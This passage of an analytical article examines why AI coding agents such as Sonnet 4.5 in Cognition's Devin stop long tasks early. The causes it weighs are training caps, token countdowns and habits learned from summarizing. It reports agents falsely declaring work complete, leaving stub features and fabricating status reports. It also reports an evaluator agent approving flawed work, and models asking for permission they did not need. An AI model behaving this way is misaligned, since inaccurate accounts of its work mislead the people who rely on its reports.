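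The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. An agent that has 60,000 tokens left but estimates 22,500 might skip a test run that would easily fit in its remaining budget.

Cognition first tried to stop the early wrap-up with instructions at the start of the conversation. These did not work, so it added reminders at the end of the prompt as well. It had more success when it switched on Anthropic's test version of the model, which had a million-token context window, but capped each session at 200,000 tokens. The model then went back to behaving normally.

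The model was not careless in general. Cognition found it more willing than earlier models to write and run short tests, and the rebuilt Devin scored 12% better on the company's own evaluations. An average score can therefore rise while a habit like wrapping up early gets worse. The model also readily ran several commands at once, which filled its context window faster and made it start wrapping up sooner.

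### What the larger window rules out

A model 150,000 tokens into a session has 50,000 tokens left in the ordinary 200,000-token window and 850,000 left in the larger 1,000,000-token window, but it rereads the same amount of text in both. Three explanations of the early wrap-up lead to different predictions for the larger window.

| Explanation | Expected behaviour at 150,000 tokens with the larger window |
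|---|---|
| A hidden training cap taught the model to stop after a certain amount of text | It still wraps up |
| The model works less well as its context grows | It still gets worse |
| The model reacts to how much room it believes it has | It carries on |

Cognition's result fits the third explanation. This fault differs from length overfitting because Sonnet 4.5 kept working when it estimated that it had enough context left. However, Cognition published no figures for the comparison, and the test version may have differed from the ordinary one in more than its context window.

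A training cap could still have contributed. If training episodes ended when the context window was full, unfinished runs earned nothing, and the model could track its remaining tokens, then training would have rewarded wrapping up as those tokens ran low. Pardo and colleagues' time-aware driver similarly learned to overtake when few steps remained. Wrapping up makes sense if the session ends when the window fills, but in a product like Devin the session can usually continue because the harness can make room.

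### Summaries and fresh starts

In October 2025, Anthropic warned in its prompting guide for Sonnet 4.5 and related models that Claude might try to wrap up as it approached the context limit. Anthropic suggested telling the model to save its progress and not stop early, because the harness would automatically compact the conversation, replacing earlier parts with a summary so that the same agent could continue.

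In a later engineering post on harness design, covered in April by InfoQ (2026), Anthropic reported that compaction alone had not been enough for Sonnet 4.5. Its engineers had to use context resets, which clear the window and start a new agent with a file describing the work so far. Resets made the harness more complicated and used extra tokens and time. According to the post, an agent with a compacted history does not start fresh. Compaction also tends to happen only when the window is nearly full, so an agent may decide to finish before compaction starts.

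Habits learned from summarizing are another possible cause. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 wrote summary files without being asked, and more of them near the end of its context window. Sometimes it spent more tokens on summaries than on the problem. Cognition took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model to store its progress outside the context. A model that has learned to write a handover when its window fills might stop once it has written one, which would look like giving up early. The larger window does not help distinguish this explanation from a learned deadline, since both depend on the model believing it is near the end.

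Performance also fell when Cognition relied on the model's notes in place of its own memory system, because the notes left out important details of the task. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% on BrowseComp, a set of hard search questions, whatever its compaction budget. Poor summaries are the likely reason, since Anthropic includes the result in an account of how Claude has become better at choosing what to remember. However, an agent that stopped too early could produce the same flat score.

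According to the harness post, Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the early wrap-up, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran each agent in one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further, describing the behaviour as "gone" when Opus 4.5 ran in the same harness and the resets as "dead weight".

### Where the token count came from

*Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, describes how the API (the interface through which other companies' programs call the model) inserts token counts into Sonnet 4.5's context. The API gives the total at the start of every request and an update after each tool call, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. Anthropic said this was meant to let the model manage long tasks without guessing how much room it had left.

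This probably explains why Cognition's trick worked. If the stated total matched the window size, a session that never passed 200,000 tokens would always have shown at least 800,000 remaining.

It is harder to explain why a model with an exact count of its remaining tokens underestimated them, and Cognition offers no reason. The updates arrive only after tool calls, so the model has to judge for itself how much its next steps will use. It may also have learned a sense of length from shorter training episodes. If those had ended at 150,000 tokens, a model that judged by transcript length would make precise estimates that were 50,000 too low. But the transcript was just as long when the model was told it had a larger window, so this habit should have persisted unless the stated total overrode it.

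The count also complicates the comparison with Opus 4.5. As of November 2026, *Context windows* stated that only Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 received it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* also listed Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 as tracking their remaining context window. The two pages conflict on those models, but neither lists Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had no count when Anthropic tested it, the behaviour may have disappeared because the model was not told how much context it had left, without any change in how Anthropic trains models to finish.

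Running Opus 4.5 with the count added, or Sonnet 4.5 with it removed, could have distinguished between the two possibilities, but neither post reports such an experiment.

### Work that agents wrongly treated as finished

An agent can also stop too soon because it does not know what is missing. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) covers software projects too long for one context window. According to ZenML's summary of the post, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, agents lost their memory between sessions, left features incomplete, repeated work and declared projects complete too early.

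The remedy was to write the missing information down. A first agent set up a feature list, a progress file and a record of code changes. Later agents worked through the project a little at a time and tested the application in a browser. Without such a list, a new agent that opens a half-built program may reasonably take it for the whole product, regardless of the step cap it trained under.

The harness-design post reports that agents also confidently praise mediocre work they have just done, especially in design, where no test gives a definite answer. In one trial, an engineer asked Opus 4.5, working alone, to build a program for making simple video games. The result looked plausible at first, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls.

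The engineer then split the work between a planner, a builder and an evaluator that clicked through the program as a user would. This version produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. The evaluator had the same weakness in early runs, when it found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work anyway. Its judgements seemed reasonable only after several rounds of changes to its prompt.

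Opus 4.6, a later model, built a music production program in a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The builder worked for over two hours without losing track of the task, but it still left some features as stubs, placeholders that look finished but do nothing. At the evaluator's second check, the record button still switched on and off without capturing any sound. The longer run did not make the builder check whether every feature worked.

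Newer products no longer leave the decision to stop to the agent doing the work. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported on Claude Code's goals feature, in which a separate evaluator decides when the work is done. Anthropic recommends setting a measurable end state, such as a test result, and stating how to prove it has been reached. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 advises developers to define success criteria and stopping rules for long-running work. Such measures help regardless of whether the agent stops early because of a cap, a lack of information or poor judgement, so their success would not show which of these was the cause.

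### Early stopping in the models of 2026

Anthropic's guides to its 2026 models still describe early stopping, but in milder forms. As of August 2026, *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes "rare cases" of two behaviours. Deep into a long session, the model may announce its next step and end its turn without taking it, or ask permission when it already has enough to proceed. It may also suggest starting a new session, offer to hand over its work, or cut the work down.

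The guide links the second behaviour mostly to harnesses that show the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. It advises developers not to show one or, if they must, to also tell the model that it has ample room. This supports the view that the token count contributed to Sonnet 4.5's behaviour.

It is also in some tension with the Budget Tracker experiments, in which agents did better when they saw how many tool calls remained. However, the tracker showed a real limit on searches and came with advice on how to use them, while a token countdown often refers to a context window that the harness can clear.

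To reduce false progress reports on long runs, Anthropic also suggests prompting Fable 5 to check each claim against a tool result from the session before reporting it, and to admit when something is unverified. In Anthropic's tests, this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to produce them. The guide doesn't give the rate of fabricated reports with or without the prompt. "Rare" has no number attached either, and might mean one long session in twenty or one in a thousand.

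Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the next version, describes similar stops on complex work. The model sometimes ends with a sentence beginning "Next, I'll" or asks whether it should apply a change the user has already requested. The guide supplies two additions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. The first opens by telling the model that it is working autonomously and that nobody is watching who can answer questions. According to the guide, that opening sentence accounts for much of the effect.

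Such a strong response to one sentence suggests that the model was treating the task as a conversation. Asking for permission is reasonable when a developer is there to answer. A training cap seems unlikely to teach this habit, because an agent that asks a question in an unattended training run gets no answer and has submitted nothing. A model rushing to beat a cap would more plausibly submit unfinished work and call it complete.

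The same addition also includes an instruction for Fable 5.1 not to stop because the context or session is long. Anthropic evidently still thought this instruction worth including, though the guide does not report how much effect it has.

Users' settings can also cause shortcuts. Claude models have an effort setting, which trades quality against speed and cost. At low effort, Fable 5.1 searches less often and answers from memory more often than Fable 5 does. When an agent skips a search, this setting may be the reason.

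Models that one company trains in the same period can evidently differ in how they finish tasks. According to *Prompting best practices*, Opus 5 checks its own work well without being told to, and verification instructions written for older models can make it check too much, so Anthropic recommends removing them. The same page lists early stopping in long agent prompts among the topics in its guide to Haiku 5.5, a small model.

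### Eight hours overnight

Cognition's later experience was much better. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (10 July 2026), Silas Alberti, Cognition's senior vice president of research, says he told Fable 5 to keep going until he woke up, and it worked for eight hours and made real progress. He says earlier models could stay on task for a few minutes or perhaps an hour.

Anthropic published this account to promote its model, and Cognition sells a product that runs on Claude. In the account, one person describes his best sessions without counting the nights when the agent stopped or went wrong. But Cognition had openly criticized Sonnet 4.5 ten months earlier, which makes the contrast more believable. The account also compares models on the hardest part of Cognition's own coding benchmark, where Fable 5 scored about 30% and the previous Opus model about 10%.

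Alberti's instruction also matters, because he explicitly asked for continued work, which many users don't do. In the AgentTime experiments, Fable 5.1, the next version, usually stopped early when asked to work for the longest periods. The tasks and harnesses differed, so both results can be right, but the overnight run is better evidence of what Fable 5 can do than of what it usually does.

According to the article, earlier models investigating faults in running systems would "confidently claim the first plausible thing they discover and then stop". It attributes this to the models having learned to give an answer no matter what, which is the closest it comes to naming a cause in training.

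A reward for answering explains only part of that behaviour. It encourages guessing, but it doesn't explain why the models stopped so soon, since they would have guessed better if they had kept looking. A step cap or a length penalty could explain that. The models may also have been unable to tell a plausible cause from the real one. Alberti reports that Fable 5 found the root cause and stated what it did not know, which suggests better judgement as well as more persistence.

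### Has anyone blamed a training cap?

Cognition, Anthropic and OpenAI do not attribute early stopping or false completion claims to a training cap in these posts and guides. Cognition comes closest to discussing training, inferring that Anthropic taught Sonnet 4.5 to store its progress in files and to anticipate how many tokens its tool calls would produce. Anthropic describes the behaviour and the remedies but does not explain how the behaviour arose. Kimi Team did blame rigid token budgets for length overfitting, but they were describing models they had trained themselves and whose limits they knew.

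If a developer doesn't mention a step cap, that is only weak evidence that it trained without one. Companies seldom publish their episode limits or how they score a run that reaches one, and a prompting guide would have little reason to mention them. The reports are much better evidence that a behaviour exists, when it appears and which workaround reduces it than of whether a cap caused it. Cognition's million-token window is useful evidence because it changed one visible condition while the model stayed broadly the same.

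Comparisons between model generations can't isolate the effect of training caps, because too much else changes. Between Cognition's two accounts, the model changed from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, the ordinary context window grew from 200,000 tokens to a million, and, according to *Context windows*, the API stopped supplying a count of the tokens remaining. Cognition probably revised Devin's prompts and tools as well, since it had rebuilt the agent for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic revised its own product too, and its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* explained in July 2026 that it could delete many instructions that older models had needed. An agent that now works through the night may have trained under a looser cap, but the larger context window and the missing token count could also explain the change.
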